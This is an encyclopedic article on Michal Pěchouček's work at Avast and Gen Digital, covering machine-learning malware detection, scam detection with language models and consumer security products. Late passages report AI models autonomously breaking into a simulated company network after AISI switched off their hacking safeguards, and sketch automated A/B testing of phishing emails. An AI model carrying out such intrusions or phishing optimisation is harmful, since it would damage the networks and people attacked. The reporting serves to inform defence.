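# Michal Pěchouček at Avast and Gen Digital: AI in Consumer Security

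## Pěchouček's role at Avast and Gen, and how consumer security works

Michal Pěchouček (born 1972) is a Czech computer scientist who has been rector of the Czech Technical University in Prague (CTU) since February 2026. From September 2019 until 2024 he was a chief technology officer, first at the Czech antivirus company Avast and then at Gen Digital, which was formed in 2022 when Avast merged with the American firm NortonLifeLock. Avast and Gen both sold security software mainly to individuals, and while in office he made three arguments about how such software should change. The first was that attackers had automated their work, so defenders would lose unless they automated theirs. The second was that attackers had shifted from targeting machines to deceiving people into clicking, paying or giving up a password. The third was that the personal data that makes this deception easier should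 stay with the people it describes instead of accumulating in company databases. He made all three arguments in the CXOTalk interview *AI and Cybersecurity* (2023), about six months after the merger.

### From the university to Avast

Pěchouček came to security from artificial intelligence. He earned a master's degree in Edinburgh in 1996, joined the staff of Czech Technical University (CTU) in 1998 and founded the Artificial Intelligence Center at its Faculty of Electrical Engineering. In his curriculum vitae, Pěchouček (2025) dates the centre to 2000, as does CTU (2026), but Avast and Gen give 2001 in their biographies of him.

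Around 2005 Pěchouček and his doctoral students began to apply machine learning to security, and a start-up, Cognitive Security, grew out of that work. In a 2021 podcast, Modern CTO's *Michal Pěchouček, CTO of Avast (Hosted by Derek Knudsen)*, he explained that the founders thought software could process network traffic much as it processes images. They used an ensemble, several models whose outputs the system combines, to look for traffic that departed from the normal pattern. Such anomalies could point to an advanced persistent threat, an intruder who stays hidden inside a network for a long time. He recalled that most people in the trade thought it was smoke and mirrors. The company licensed research results from CTU, according to Pěchouček (2025), in *Odpovědi Michal Pěchoučka na otázky z akademické obce*, his written answers to the university's staff and students.

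Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, bought Cognitive Security in 2013. Pěchouček set up Cisco's research and development centre in Prague and ran it until 2016, then went back to CTU to head the Department of Computer Science. He stood for rector in 2017 and lost.

Ondřej Vlček, Avast's technology chief and incoming chief executive, offered Pěchouček the job of CTO. Avast (2019) announced the appointment on 2 July, and Pěchouček started on 1 September. He said he was drawn by the customers, because he could use AI to protect ordinary people instead of helping large companies to automate, and he connected this with having grown up behind the Iron Curtain. In Czech Technical University's *Michal Pěchouček to become the CTO of Avast*, Vlček said that Pěchouček would further the company's research in AI, machine learning and cybersecurity and lead the teams behind its core technology.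 A month after starting, Pěchouček described the job more grandly in Security Boulevard's *Avast CTO Michal Pechoucek Says AI Can Broaden Our View*: "My charter is to understand the future."

### The organisation and its research ties

By 2021 Pěchouček managed about 200 people, whom he grouped by "horizon", his term for how soon their work had to produce results. Analysts fought attackers minute by minute and had to deliver immediately or within half a day. A second group had three to eighteen months to build tools that made the analysts faster. A third tried to invent products that would matter in two or three years. The analysts could not take risks, because a mistake would leave someone unprotected that same day, but the inventors could hardly work without taking them. Pěchouček told Modern CTO that getting these people to work together was his biggest organisational challenge, and that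 he would lose the benefit if he kept them apart.

He described a second divide, between security specialists and AI researchers. The researchers wanted data and tended to undervalue what the specialists had learned over years of practice. The specialists saw malware (software written to harm a device or its user) multiply faster than they could examine it, and came to accept more automation as long as they kept control. He had struggled to bring the two groups together at Cisco but said it worked at Avast, though he was judging a department he managed.

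The main engineering offices were in Prague and Brno, with smaller teams in London, Belgrade and Berkeley. In October 2021, Avast listed three senior people under its technology division: Daria Loi for innovation, Andrew Gardner for research and AI, and Siggi Stefnisson for Threat Labs, the group that studies new malware (Avast, 2021). Stefnisson led more than 100 security experts there, according to Qwoted's *Siggi Stefnisson*, a profile for journalists.

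Avast had ties with CTU before it hired Pěchouček. While still at the university, he had done the most to create the Avast Chair of Cybersecurity, and in 2019 he set up a joint AI and Cybersecurity Laboratory there with Avast's money. Three AI scientists went with him to the company and kept one day a week for teaching and advising doctoral students. He remained a professor and head of the AI Center, so he directed technology at a company that paid for research at his own university.

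Avast also worked with UC Berkeley, Stanford, King's College London and University College London. Pěchouček described recruitment more concretely than the other results. He said these links let the company meet students early and interest them in its work, and that it was very successful at hiring junior people this way. Experienced engineers remained scarce. The 2019 announcement lists hopes for the Prague laboratory, such as CTU keeping its best researchers, but no deliverables. Among technical results, Pěchouček cited hierarchical multi-instance learning, a machine-learning method for nested data of varying size, which his teams were bringing into malware detection.

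### The merger and his departure

NortonLifeLock was what remained of the American security company Symantec after it sold half of its business in 2019. Avast's board accepted NortonLifeLock's offer of about 8 billion dollars in August 2021, and the deal closed in September 2022. Fortune (2025) calls it a merger. The Czech magazine E15, in an interview that Czech Technical University (2026) republished in July, calls it a takeover, which fits better because NortonLifeLock was the buyer. The combined company, Gen, owned Norton, Avast, LifeLock, Avira, AVG and CCleaner. Its managers also cut costs, and told shareholders in the *2024 Annual Report* (2024) that they had reached annual savings of about 300 million dollars within 18 months.

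Pěchouček kept his title and now held it for the whole group. In 2024 Gen published *The AI Revolution of Good and Bad*, a white paper he wrote with Somol, Salat, Afroz and Pevný. Its stated purpose is to review aspects of current and future AI technology that people could see as problematic or harmful, so that societies can prepare for them. Pěchouček is the fourth listed author, and the paper presents the five writers' joint views.

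He left Gen in 2024. His CV gives only years for the post, 2022 to 2024, and E15 wrote in July 2026 that he had left "the year before last". On 4 September 2024, Watson (2024) quoted Stefnisson as Gen's chief technology officer in *Gen reveals 46% surge in cyberattacks; AI scams grow rapidly*, so the handover had happened by then. That November, Gen (2024) gave Stefnisson's title as "Cyber Safety CTO".

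Stefnisson took over the core technology and the teams behind the security engines, the parts of the products that detect threats. Howie Xu now handles innovation, which had also been Pěchouček's responsibility. Fintech Meetup's *Howie Xu* lists him as Gen's chief AI and innovation officer, but it is unclear whether he took over innovation directly from Pěchouček. Gen's author page, *Michal Pechoucek*, still presented Pěchouček as chief technology officer in August 2026.

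Pěchouček told E15 that he had gradually come to think that working with people does more for society's resilience than relying on technology, and that this was partly why he chose academia. This explains why he returned to the university better than it explains why he left Gen when he did. CTU's Academic Senate elected him rector in October 2025, and his four-year term began on 1 February 2026.

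### How a consumer security product works

A large company usually has staff or a contractor to review the alerts from its security software, but a household has nobody to do this. The program on a family laptop has to block a file or let it through by itself, within moments, and the owner can rarely tell whether the decision was right.

The oldest way of doing this is the signature, a fixed pattern by which a security program recognises a known malicious file. The simplest signature is a fingerprint of the entire file, a short code that the program calculates from the file's contents and looks up in a list. This is quick and almost never wrong, but an attacker can evade it by changing a single byte, which changes the fingerprint. Analysts therefore also write looser patterns. Avast's analysts used YARA, a common language for writing them as rules. A YARA rule lists pieces of text or code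 that occur in a family of malware and sets a condition, for instance that a file must contain any two of five listed pieces. The rule still works after small changes to the file. However, someone has to see and study the malware before a signature can be written, and the malware spreads in the meantime.

A classifier can go further. It is a program trained on examples to sort new items into classes, such as malicious and clean. Engineers collect many files they already know to be malicious or clean. In the traditional approach, they also choose the features, the measurable properties the classifier relies on, such as the size of the file, the system functions it calls, and whether part of it is scrambled. Training then sets the weight of each feature so that the output matches the known answers as often as possible. The classifier can then score a file nobody has seen before, and the company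 decides at what score the product should step in. Pěchouček told CXOTalk that the industry had ended up building a separate classifier for every type of attack, each with features that experts designed by hand, and that this took more experts than anyone could find.

Lowering the threshold for that score catches more malware but also produces more false positives, which are clean files, pages or messages that the product wrongly flags as malicious. Because nearly everything on a computer is clean, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a product checks ten new files a day on each of 400 million devices, one file in 10,000 is malicious, and the classifier catches 99 per cent of those. It will stop about 396,000 malicious files a day. If it also flags one clean file in 100,000, it raises about 40,000 false alarms a day, and about one alert in eleven is wrong. If it flags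 one clean file in 1,000, the false alarms rise to about four million, and about ten alerts in eleven are wrong. When most alerts are wrong, users stop reading them or remove the program. Worse, deleting a wrongly flagged operating system file can stop the computer from starting.

The company keeps its signatures and classifiers up to date using telemetry, the data that a security product sends it from users' devices, such as fingerprints of new files or the addresses of suspicious pages. If a file turns out to be malicious on one computer, the company can soon block it on all the others, and the file becomes a training example. A vendor with more devices therefore sees new attacks sooner, which gives large companies an advantage over small ones.

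The industry's statistics also come from telemetry, and they need careful reading because telemetry misses attacks that the product doesn't detect. According to Watson, Gen reported in 2024 that it was blocking more than a billion unique attacks a month across 500 million users. That is roughly two per user a month. The figure measures how many attacks the software stopped, but it doesn't show how many people would otherwise have lost money or data.

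Avast gained its wide reach by giving away its basic product. The company, founded in Prague in 1988, started doing this in 2001, when it was in financial trouble. It had a million users by 2004, 20 million by 2006, 200 million by 2013, and more than 435 million during Pěchouček's time there. Its income came from the minority of users who paid for extra features, about 3 per cent in 2013. The share is higher at Gen, which also has Norton's customers. Gen counted more than 65 million paying customers in 2024, and Fortune reported nearly 500 million users a year later, which puts the share at about one in eight.

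Devices belonging to users who pay nothing also supply telemetry. Pěchouček told CXOTalk that Avast could see close to half a billion devices, "a huge part of the Internet", because of its free products. Until January 2020, Avast also sold browsing data collected from these devices through a subsidiary called Jumpshot.

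## Machine learning against automated malware

Pěchouček told Modern CTO that attackers who generate malware by program can produce more of it by paying for more computing, while a defender who relies on analysts has to find and train more people. The attackers' output can grow exponentially, and the defender loses because the analysts cannot keep up. He wanted machines to handle machine-made attacks so that people would be free to deal with those crafted by hand.

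Pěchouček judged AI by how much it multiplied an analyst's work. He said most AI researchers set out to replace whatever people do, but "I don't optimize how many people I can fire." He wanted each hour of an analyst's time to count for a hundred times more, though he gave no measured figure for the gain.

The defender's position is better than this argument implies, because one good YARA rule can block a whole family of malware on hundreds of millions of devices, so analysts don't have to deal with every malicious file separately. Variety wears analysts out, because they have to keep up with new families, altered versions that slip past the old rule, and new kinds of data to search. This is why Pěchouček objected to building a separate classifier by hand for every type of attack. A company that tracks 20 types of attack in five kinds of data might need 100 classifiers, and would have to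 rebuild many whenever attackers changed their methods. He wanted a general method that engineers could retrain on new data without redesigning it.

### Learning from nested data

The data he had in mind were in JSON, a text format for structured information. A JSON file consists of single values, lists, and dictionaries, which are sets of named fields, and any list or dictionary can contain others. Pěchouček told CXOTalk that 70 per cent of all files on the Internet are JSON. He gave no source for this, but security tools certainly produce a great deal of it. One such tool is the sandbox, an isolated virtual computer on which analysts run a suspicious program and record what it does. Bošanský, Kouba and colleagues (2022), in *Avast-CTU Public CAPE Dataset*, print a sandbox report that looks roughly like this when shortened:

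```
{
  "behavior": {
    "executed_commands": ["...\Temp\FFFF450D.exe",
                          "...\Windows\spcmachine.exe"],
    "files": [...]
  },
  "static": {
    "sections": [{"name": ".text", "entropy": 5.83}, ...],
    "imports": [{"dll": "USER32.dll",
                 "functions": ["GetFocus", ...]}, ...]
  }
}
```

The "behavior" part records what the program did when it ran. It started from a temporary folder and launched a second program from a folder with a Windows name. The "static" part describes the file itself, including the libraries it loads and the functions it uses from each.

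A traditional classifier needs the same number of inputs for every file, but this program loads four libraries and another might load forty. An engineer can instead count the libraries or check for a few suspicious functions, but either shortcut discards information, and someone has to devise new ones for every new report format.

Hierarchical multi-instance learning takes the nested report as it is. It grew out of an older problem in which a classifier receives a "bag" of items and has to label the bag as a whole. Pevný and Somol (2017), in *Discriminative models for multi-instance problems with tree-structure*, extended this to bags that contain other bags. For a list B, the model calculates

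h(B) = g(pool of f(x) over all x in B)

Here f is a small neural network that turns each item x into a fixed number of values, called its embedding. The pooling step combines the embeddings by taking the mean or maximum of each value, so the result has the same length whether the list has three items or three thousand. Another small network, g, then processes that result.

Suppose a program wrote three files: a document, a program in a temporary folder, and a settings file. Suppose also that f gives each file two values:

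- document: (0.1, 0.0)
- program: (0.9, 0.6)
- settings file: (0.2, 0.3)

The mean is (0.4, 0.3) and the maximum is (0.9, 0.6). If g simply adds the two values, h(B) is 0.7 with the mean and 1.5 with the maximum. If the program then writes 97 more harmless documents, the mean falls to about (0.11, 0.01), so h(B) falls to about 0.12 with the mean but stays at 1.5 with the maximum. The maximum can therefore reveal a single suspicious item in a long list, while the mean reflects how common something is. Bošanský and colleagues gave their model both the mean and the maximum.

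The result for the list then becomes one field of the dictionary that contains the list. Fields can hold different kinds of data, so the model embeds each with its own function, puts the results side by side and passes them through another layer. *Malicious Internet Entity Detection Using Local Graph Inference* (2024) states the rule that items in a list must share a structure but the fields of a dictionary need not. The model repeats these steps until it has one set of values for the whole report, from which a final layer calculates the verdict. If a field is missing, the model substitutes a value it learned in training.

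Training requires a label only for the report as a whole, so nobody has to mark which of a hundred thousand lines was malicious. As *Using Neural Network Formalism to Solve Multiple-Instance Problems* (2016) explains, the usual method of training neural networks passes the error back through the pooling step and adjusts f as well. Engineers no longer have to design features, but they still make many other choices, such as what the sandbox records and how large the networks are.

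### Explaining a verdict to an analyst

Pěchouček compared malware analysts to doctors, who trust their own judgement and see no need for a machine to make the diagnosis. He thought analysts would accept a classifier only if they could see the reasons for its decisions. Pevný, Lisý and colleagues (2022), with Pěchouček as the last of five authors, presented a way to provide those reasons in *Explaining Classifiers Trained on Raw Hierarchical Multiple-Instance Data*. They define an explanation as the smallest part of the input that the classifier still puts in the same class as the whole. In one example, a network scan describes a device in dozens of fields, but the classifier can recognise it as an audio device from the manufacturer's name alone, "Sonos, Inc."

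Finding the smallest part by trying every combination is hopeless, since even 100 values can be combined in more than 10^30 ways. The algorithm takes a shortcut:

1. It ranks the parts of the report by their influence on the verdict, for example by how much the classifier's confidence changes, on average, when a part is present.
2. It adds parts in that order until the confidence reaches 90 per cent of its level for the full report.
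3. It tries to remove each part again and discards any it can do without.

The best versions work from the top down, first dropping the main branches of the report that don't matter and then looking inside the ones that remain.

To test this on data with a known right answer, the researchers generated 420 artificial datasets modelled on real records of network devices, hepatitis patients and chemical molecules, and planted a pattern in each that alone decided the class. They counted the values in each explanation that didn't belong to the planted pattern. One of their top-down versions left 0.09 surplus values on average and took 0.05 seconds. Even after tuning, GNN Explainer, an existing tool for neural networks that work on graphs, left 2.39 and took about a second. When the researchers added their removal step to GNN Explainer, it left only 0.10 surplus values, so that step accounted for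 most of the difference in quality. The new method was still about twenty times faster.

They also tried it on 60 sandbox reports averaging about 99,000 elements each. The fastest version took 38 seconds per report and returned one or two values, while GNN Explainer took nearly seven minutes and returned about 70. The tool is suited to analysts in a laboratory, because a program on a family laptop can't hold up a file for 38 seconds.

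Many of these explanations consisted only of the date the sandbox had started. The malicious and clean files came from different periods, and the classifier had learned to tell the periods apart, so it would have scored well in testing but failed in use. The researchers neutralised the time fields and retrained the classifier, after which the explanations made sense. This is the paper's best evidence that explanations are useful, though it concerns the people who build classifiers. The experiments didn't measure whether malware analysts worked faster or made better decisions. Pěchouček said that his analysts trusted AI more when it came with good explanations.

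He also had the AI researchers express their detectors' results as YARA rules, which Avast's analysts already wrote and the company already sent to users' devices. An analyst can read a YARA rule, test it on clean files, and correct or withdraw it, none of which is practical with thousands of numerical weights. This fits his remark that analysts accepted automation as long as they kept control. The rules are probably less flexible than the classifiers behind them, which may recognise variations that a fixed pattern misses.

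### Accuracy on later malware

Bošanský and colleagues released a dataset of sandbox reports on 48,976 malicious files from ten families. Its authors include three of Pěchouček's co-authors on the explanation paper, but not Pěchouček himself. Most of the files date from 2017 to 2019. The team ran the files at CTU in the summer of 2021 on virtual machines disguised as ordinary home computers, with Spotify, some documents and a password saved in Chrome.

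They trained a hierarchical multi-instance model to classify files by family, using the 37,512 files that had appeared before August 2019, and tested it on the 11,464 that appeared later. It classified 99.5 per cent of the training files correctly and 94.5 per cent of the later ones.

A second model was given only the static part of each report. It scored 96.7 per cent in training but only about 63 per cent on the later files. Most of the drop came from two families whose appearance had changed, Emotet and Qakbot. The static model recognised just 2 per cent of the later Emotet files, compared with 87 per cent for the model that also used behavioural data. When the team mixed old and new files at random before dividing them, the static model scored well above 95 per cent. Such a test hides the effect of malware changing over time, which is the most important problem in practice.

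These results support learning from behaviour, but that requires running the file or simulating a run, which takes far more time and computing than reading the file's static properties. This approach suits a company's servers better than a home computer that has to decide immediately.

Perera and Jiang (2025) got better results on the same data. In *BEACON*, they split the reports into pieces, used a Google language model to turn the pieces into embeddings, and trained a neural network on them. With the same division by date, they reached 98.5 per cent on the later files. A much simpler network, modelled on the 2022 classifier, still reached 98.1 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the language model's embeddings.

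The comparison somewhat favours the newer method. Bošanský and colleagues had used default settings and only 200 training steps, because they meant their model as a starting point for others. The language model is also newer than the malware, and its training text may have included descriptions of these well-known families. Even so, a general-purpose model not designed for nested data beat the specialised method. This weakens the case for hierarchical multi-instance learning but strengthens Pěchouček's broader case for general methods over hand-built ones.

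### False positives and the antivirus already in Windows

Every file in the dataset is malicious, so these percentages do not measure how often a model would flag a clean file. Bošanský and colleagues say a malware classifier needs a false-positive rate of about 0.01 per cent because security products work in layers. If one layer misses a malicious file, another may still catch it, but a false alarm from any layer reaches the user.

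A false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent produces 100,000 false alarms on a billion clean files. In the earlier example of 400 million devices, it produces about 400,000 a day, roughly as many as the malicious files the product stops, so about half of all alerts would be wrong. A vendor of that size needs a lower rate or a second check before it acts on a verdict. Attackers can also deceive learned detectors, and Pěchouček said in 2021 that they had started trying to deceive Avast's.

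Many people would say that a household needs no antivirus beyond Microsoft Defender, which comes with Windows. Pěchouček's case for machine learning is not in itself a case for installing Avast or Norton, because if defence has to be automated, Microsoft can automate it too. The 2022 papers report laboratory tests of models and compare no finished products, so they don't show whether a household needs more than Defender. A classifier that names malware families very accurately adds little to a household's safety if Defender already blocks the same files. To find out, someone would need to run Defender and its rivals on the same new malware and the same clean files, as laboratories such as AV-Comparatives and AV-TEST do, and give as much weight to false alarms as to missed attacks.

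### His forecasts about AI-made attacks

In 2021 Pěchouček described the malware he was seeing as "AI-based". By 2023 Avast's threat researchers had shown that ChatGPT could generate malware, but he doubted that this changed much for criminals. He told CXOTalk that scripts that write malware automatically had circulated for 15 years, and that writing the code was only a small part of running a malware business. He expected language models to make a far bigger difference to scams.

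In their 2024 white paper, Somol and colleagues, including Pěchouček, wrote that attackers had so far made limited use of powerful AI because it was expensive and simpler methods still worked. This is hard to reconcile with his 2021 statement unless "AI" there included the older scripts. His case for automated defence holds either way, because it depends on how cheaply attackers can produce malware, not on the technique they use. Somol and colleagues called the situation "only temporary". As people updated their devices and operating systems became more secure, the simple methods would stop working, and AI would "inevitably" become a basic tool of all attacks. They expected both attackers and defenders to adopt AI rapidly, above all to search for vulnerabilities.

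In the July 2026 E15 interview republished by Czech Technical University, Pěchouček said he had long warned that AI would one day carry out cyberattacks, and added that "now it is happening". He didn't name a case. That summer, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Evidence of wider criminal use came in November, when Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-driven attacks on organisations since September.

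The forecast correctly predicted that attackers would adopt AI but was mostly wrong about why. According to the NCSC, the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and their AI tools gave them no abilities that a typical attacker had previously lacked. They had started using AI because capable models had become cheap, even though the old methods still worked.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how cheap a skilled attack has become. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost of a successful run was 168 dollars for GPT-6.2 Astra and 429 dollars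 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). This is close to the attacker Pěchouček described in 2021, who scales by paying for computing.

However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The target was a company, and the test didn't involve home users or consumer antivirus software. At 168 dollars per break-in, breaking into a family laptop is rarely worth the money.

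It is less certain that defenders can use AI in the same way, as Pěchouček's plan to set machines against machines requires. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). He expected AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defences struggled to keep up. False positives are one reason to expect the same imbalance in consumer security. If a security company's program wrongly deletes one system file, it may disable a customer's computer, whereas an attacker whose program fails a thousand times loses only some computing time.

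## Scams, generative AI and the user's part in defence

Pěchouček told the Modern CTO Podcast in 2021 that attacking devices and networks had become "boring" because people were the easiest way in. He said that 90 per cent of attacks relied on human error, such as clicking on the wrong thing or typing private data into the wrong page. In 2023 he told CXOTalk that 70 per cent of the attacks in Gen's own data were phishing and scams, and 30 per cent were classical malware aimed at devices and networks. Phishing means deceiving someone, usually by message or fake website, into giving up credentials, data or money.

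The 90 per cent figure describes how attacks get in and the 70 per cent figure describes what kind of attack they are, so the two don't show a fall. Some attacks belong to both the 90 per cent and the 30 per cent outside the second figure. Gen's *Threat Report H1 2026* (2026) describes emails that spread banking malware in Czechia, Slovakia and Poland by posing as ordinary business letters. One read: "I am attaching a scanned copy of the shipment." The emails work by tricking a person into opening the attachment, but the attachment is malware.

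Gen has since changed its categories several times. Gen's *Norton Consumer Cyber Safety Pulse Report* (2023) put all forms of human manipulation at over 75 per cent of digital threats. Gen (2026) found that 41 per cent of attacks in 2025 began with malicious advertising. In the first half of 2026, scams made up almost 46 per cent of detections and malicious advertising almost 30 per cent. An advertisement can lead to a fake shop or to malware, so neither the scam share nor the sum of the two shares confirms or refutes Pěchouček's 70 per cent.

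All of these figures come from one company's telemetry. *Trust is becoming the attack surface*, a commentary from July 2026, points out that they depend on Gen's customers, products and detection methods, and do not measure shares of crime worldwide. Gen also attributed part of a 61.6 per cent rise in technical-support scams to a new filter that caught more of them.

Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), based on interviews with 4,682 American adults, comes closer to measuring harm. About nine in ten had encountered a cyberattack or an attempted scam, and 17 per cent had lost money to one, including people who later got it back. The survey can't establish the ratio of scams to malware, but it supports Pěchouček's broader point that deception is a common danger for ordinary people.

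### What a cognitive attack needs

Pěchouček used the term "cognitive attack" for an attack that works by deceiving a person and not by breaking into a device. He told CXOTalk that a successful one needs three things:

- data about the victim, such as what they read and like, so that the message can be personal
- a stolen identity, because people are more likely to trust a message from a friend
- an AI model that writes believable text

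Large language models learn from huge amounts of text and can both write and classify it. They had just made the third ingredient easy to obtain, and he expected such attacks to increase sharply.

Two schemes from 2026 show how much scammers can do with the first two ingredients. In one, fraudsters obtained details of real hotel bookings and wrote to the guests about a supposed payment problem. The trip, hotel and dates were correct, and only the request for money was false. In the other, which Gen calls GhostPairing, attackers tricked people into approving the attacker's browser as a linked device on their WhatsApp account. The attacker could then read their conversations and write to their friends from the real account, without stealing a password.

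Neither scheme depends on AI. Gen's researchers wrote that AI "improves the packaging" of scams in which callers or texters pose as relatives, but doesn't replace the old methods of urgency and emotional pressure. Pěchouček's list of ingredients describes targeted fraud well, but fake shops, the most common scam in Gen's figures, need hardly any of them. A convincing shop and a paid advertisement are enough for fraud in bulk. Gen blocked 114.2 million fake-shop attacks in the first half of 2026, more than 10 million of them from one large variant that used disposable web addresses and online advertisements.

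Pěchouček worried most that attackers would automate the improvement of phishing emails. They already sent emails, looked at which ones worked and adjusted the next batch. This is A/B testing, which compares two versions on similar groups. Suppose an attacker sends each version to 10,000 people, and one gets 100 clicks and the other 150. A program could keep the second, have a language model write ten variations of it and test those the same afternoon. Pěchouček compared this to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. A tracker in the email or browser would report the results, so no person would have to take part.

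Michael Krigsman, the host of CXOTalk, thought he had seen such testing. He kept receiving approaches from invented women whose profiles differed in one detail at a time. Gen's study of advertising on Meta's platforms offers broader but still indirect evidence. Of 14.57 million advertisements shown in the EU and UK over 23 days, nearly one in three was related to a scam, yet these drew under 3 per cent of all views. Scammers evidently ran large numbers of small, short-lived advertisements from disposable accounts. That would suit constant testing, but it would also help them stay ahead of takedowns. Gen didn't show that a program was learning from the results.

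### Detecting scams with language models

Pěchouček wanted to use the same technology in defence. People often asked him why they couldn't simply paste a suspicious message into ChatGPT. He answered that a security company has to be certain before it tells someone not to click, and that a general model doesn't provide that certainty.

Gen's teams therefore added one step before the model's verdict and one after it. First, they gave the model a small set of sample cases and the context in which the user had received the message. For a text about an unpaid parcel fee, these might include several known parcel scams, a few genuine courier notices and the age of the linked website. Then they checked that the model hadn't produced nonsense before the answer reached the user. Pěchouček didn't explain how this check worked. It is the harder step, because a list of known bad sites can't confirm a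 verdict on a new one, and a second language model may make the same mistake as the first.

Later studies support his caution about general models. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026) reports that generative AI recognised 927 of 1,026 scams, or about 90 per cent. It caught 120 of 121 parcel scams but only 67 of 92 fake shops, the type that Gen was blocking in large numbers. These counts cover only scams, so they don't measure false positives. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) measured both missed scams and false positives in text messages. GPT-5 missed 18.8 per cent of the scams, the most of any model tested, while Mistral Fraud wrongly flagged 60.2 per cent of the harmless messages.

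The same paper gives a good reason to read the message as well as check the link. Its researchers ran 31,288 web addresses from scam texts through VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from more than 70 security engines, including Avast's. Most engines failed to flag many of the addresses, even some that were several years old.

### What Gen built

Norton Genie, the scam checker Gen released during Pěchouček's time there, came close to the companion he had in mind. Gen opened it for early access in five countries in July 2023 (Gen, 2023). Users upload a screenshot or paste in a message, and Genie tells them whether it looks like a scam, explains why and answers further questions. The launch announcement quotes Vlček, by then Gen's president, but doesn't name Genie's designers. In March 2026, Norton also made Genie available as an app inside ChatGPT, according to TechIntelPro's *Norton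 Launches Genie AI Scam Protection Assistant Directly in ChatGPT* (2026).

The later products require less of the user. Avast Scam Guardian, released in June 2025 after Pěchouček had left, includes a chat assistant, but it also scans the content and code of websites for hidden scams. The paid version checks emails before the user opens them. TechRadar's *Avast launches another free scam protection tool* notes that the free version runs in the background and is on by default.

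Avast Deepfake Guard followed in February 2026. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video used to deceive. The program analyses the sound of English-language videos on the user's own computer and looks for manipulated media combined with signs of a scam. It works automatically on certain new AI-capable PCs, but owners of other computers must switch it on or install it themselves. Gen says in *Avast Expands Scam Guardian Globally and Launches Deepfake Guard* (2026) that it detected 159,378 unique deepfake scams in the last quarter of 2025.

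It makes sense to look for scams as well as fakery. In the first half of 2026, Gen classified only about 3.2 per cent of the AI-related videos its customers came across as scams, so a program that warned about every such video would raise a false alarm about 97 times in 100. Somol and colleagues, including Pěchouček, had already argued in 2024 that content isn't a problem merely because AI made it.

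Gen gave no accuracy figure for Genie, Scam Guardian or Deepfake Guard when it launched them, and its count of detected deepfakes doesn't measure accuracy. There is little independent evidence of how well these products judge messages. In *We tested 4 popular scam-detection apps*, journalists at the American broadcaster KSL found that only Genie flagged their phishing email, but this result rests on a single email. Artifact Security's *Scam & Phishing Test Plan H1 2026* (2026) sets out a proper comparison that includes Genie, but it doesn't contain any results.

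Laboratories have tested Gen's website blocking more thoroughly, with very different results. In AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Comparative Test* (2025), Avast and Norton each blocked 95 per cent of 250 phishing sites and raised no false alarms on 250 clean ones. *ReDence* (2026), a paper introducing a rival detection method, tested four common tools on 4,042 scam sites that its own method had found. Norton's browser extension did best but initially covered only 20.1 per cent of them. Microsoft SmartScreen came last with 15.2 per cent.

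AV-Comparatives chose sites that try to collect personal information, while *ReDence* covered 17 categories of scam and measured protection soon after discovery. *ReDence* also used only sites that its own method could find, which puts the other tools at a disadvantage in the comparison. Still, blocking "95 per cent of phishing sites" doesn't mean blocking 95 per cent of scams. For people deciding whether they need more than Microsoft's free protection, Norton's advantage on the *ReDence* sites was real but small, and about four in five sites got past Norton at first.

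### Who should carry the defence

If software misses that much, defence depends heavily on the user. Pěchouček thought the antivirus industry had neglected users for 30 years by selling what he called "you do not need to worry" security. He told the Modern CTO Podcast that this was a "foundational mistake" because people who paid ten dollars a month assumed they were safe and stopped being careful. He also admitted a commercial motive, since products that customers never think about had become hard to sell.

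Pěchouček wanted to build a "cybersecurity Fitbit" that would make users "co-responsible" for their security. It would show people how often they changed their passwords, what they clicked on and which sites needed extra care, and use game elements to encourage better habits. It would also adapt to each user, because his cautious parents and his more adventurous daughters faced different dangers.

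The opposing view is that people can't spot scams reliably enough, however good the advice, because a single misjudged message on a tired day is all a fraudster needs. Somol and colleagues conceded that the usual advice to look for bad grammar had stopped working, because AI writes perfect grammar in almost any language. A bank, by contrast, can see that twenty strangers have just paid the same new account, and a phone company can see one text going to thousands of numbers. Gen's own figures support this view. A single text-message campaign accounted for 39 per cent of the family-impersonation scams it blocked in the first half of 2026, so a phone network that stopped that campaign would have spared many people from having to judge the message themselves.

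Supporters of this view also want the companies to bear the losses, because a bank that pays for fraud has a reason to prevent it. Since October 2024, Britain has required payment firms to refund up to 85,000 pounds to most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, provides for duties on telecoms companies and digital platforms as well as banks to prevent and disrupt scams, with large fines for failure, but it doesn't guarantee victims a refund.

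### Evidence on training and refunds

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the best test of training, carried out at the hospital system UC San Diego Health. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees. They randomly assigned employees to receive one of several kinds of training, or none, when they fell for a message. On average, the trained employees' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained employees'. Having recently completed the compulsory annual course made no significant difference.

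The choice of bait affected click rates far more than training did. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, while about 30 per cent clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. This makes Pěchouček's worry about automated testing more serious, because an attacker who finds the right bait can get many more clicks.

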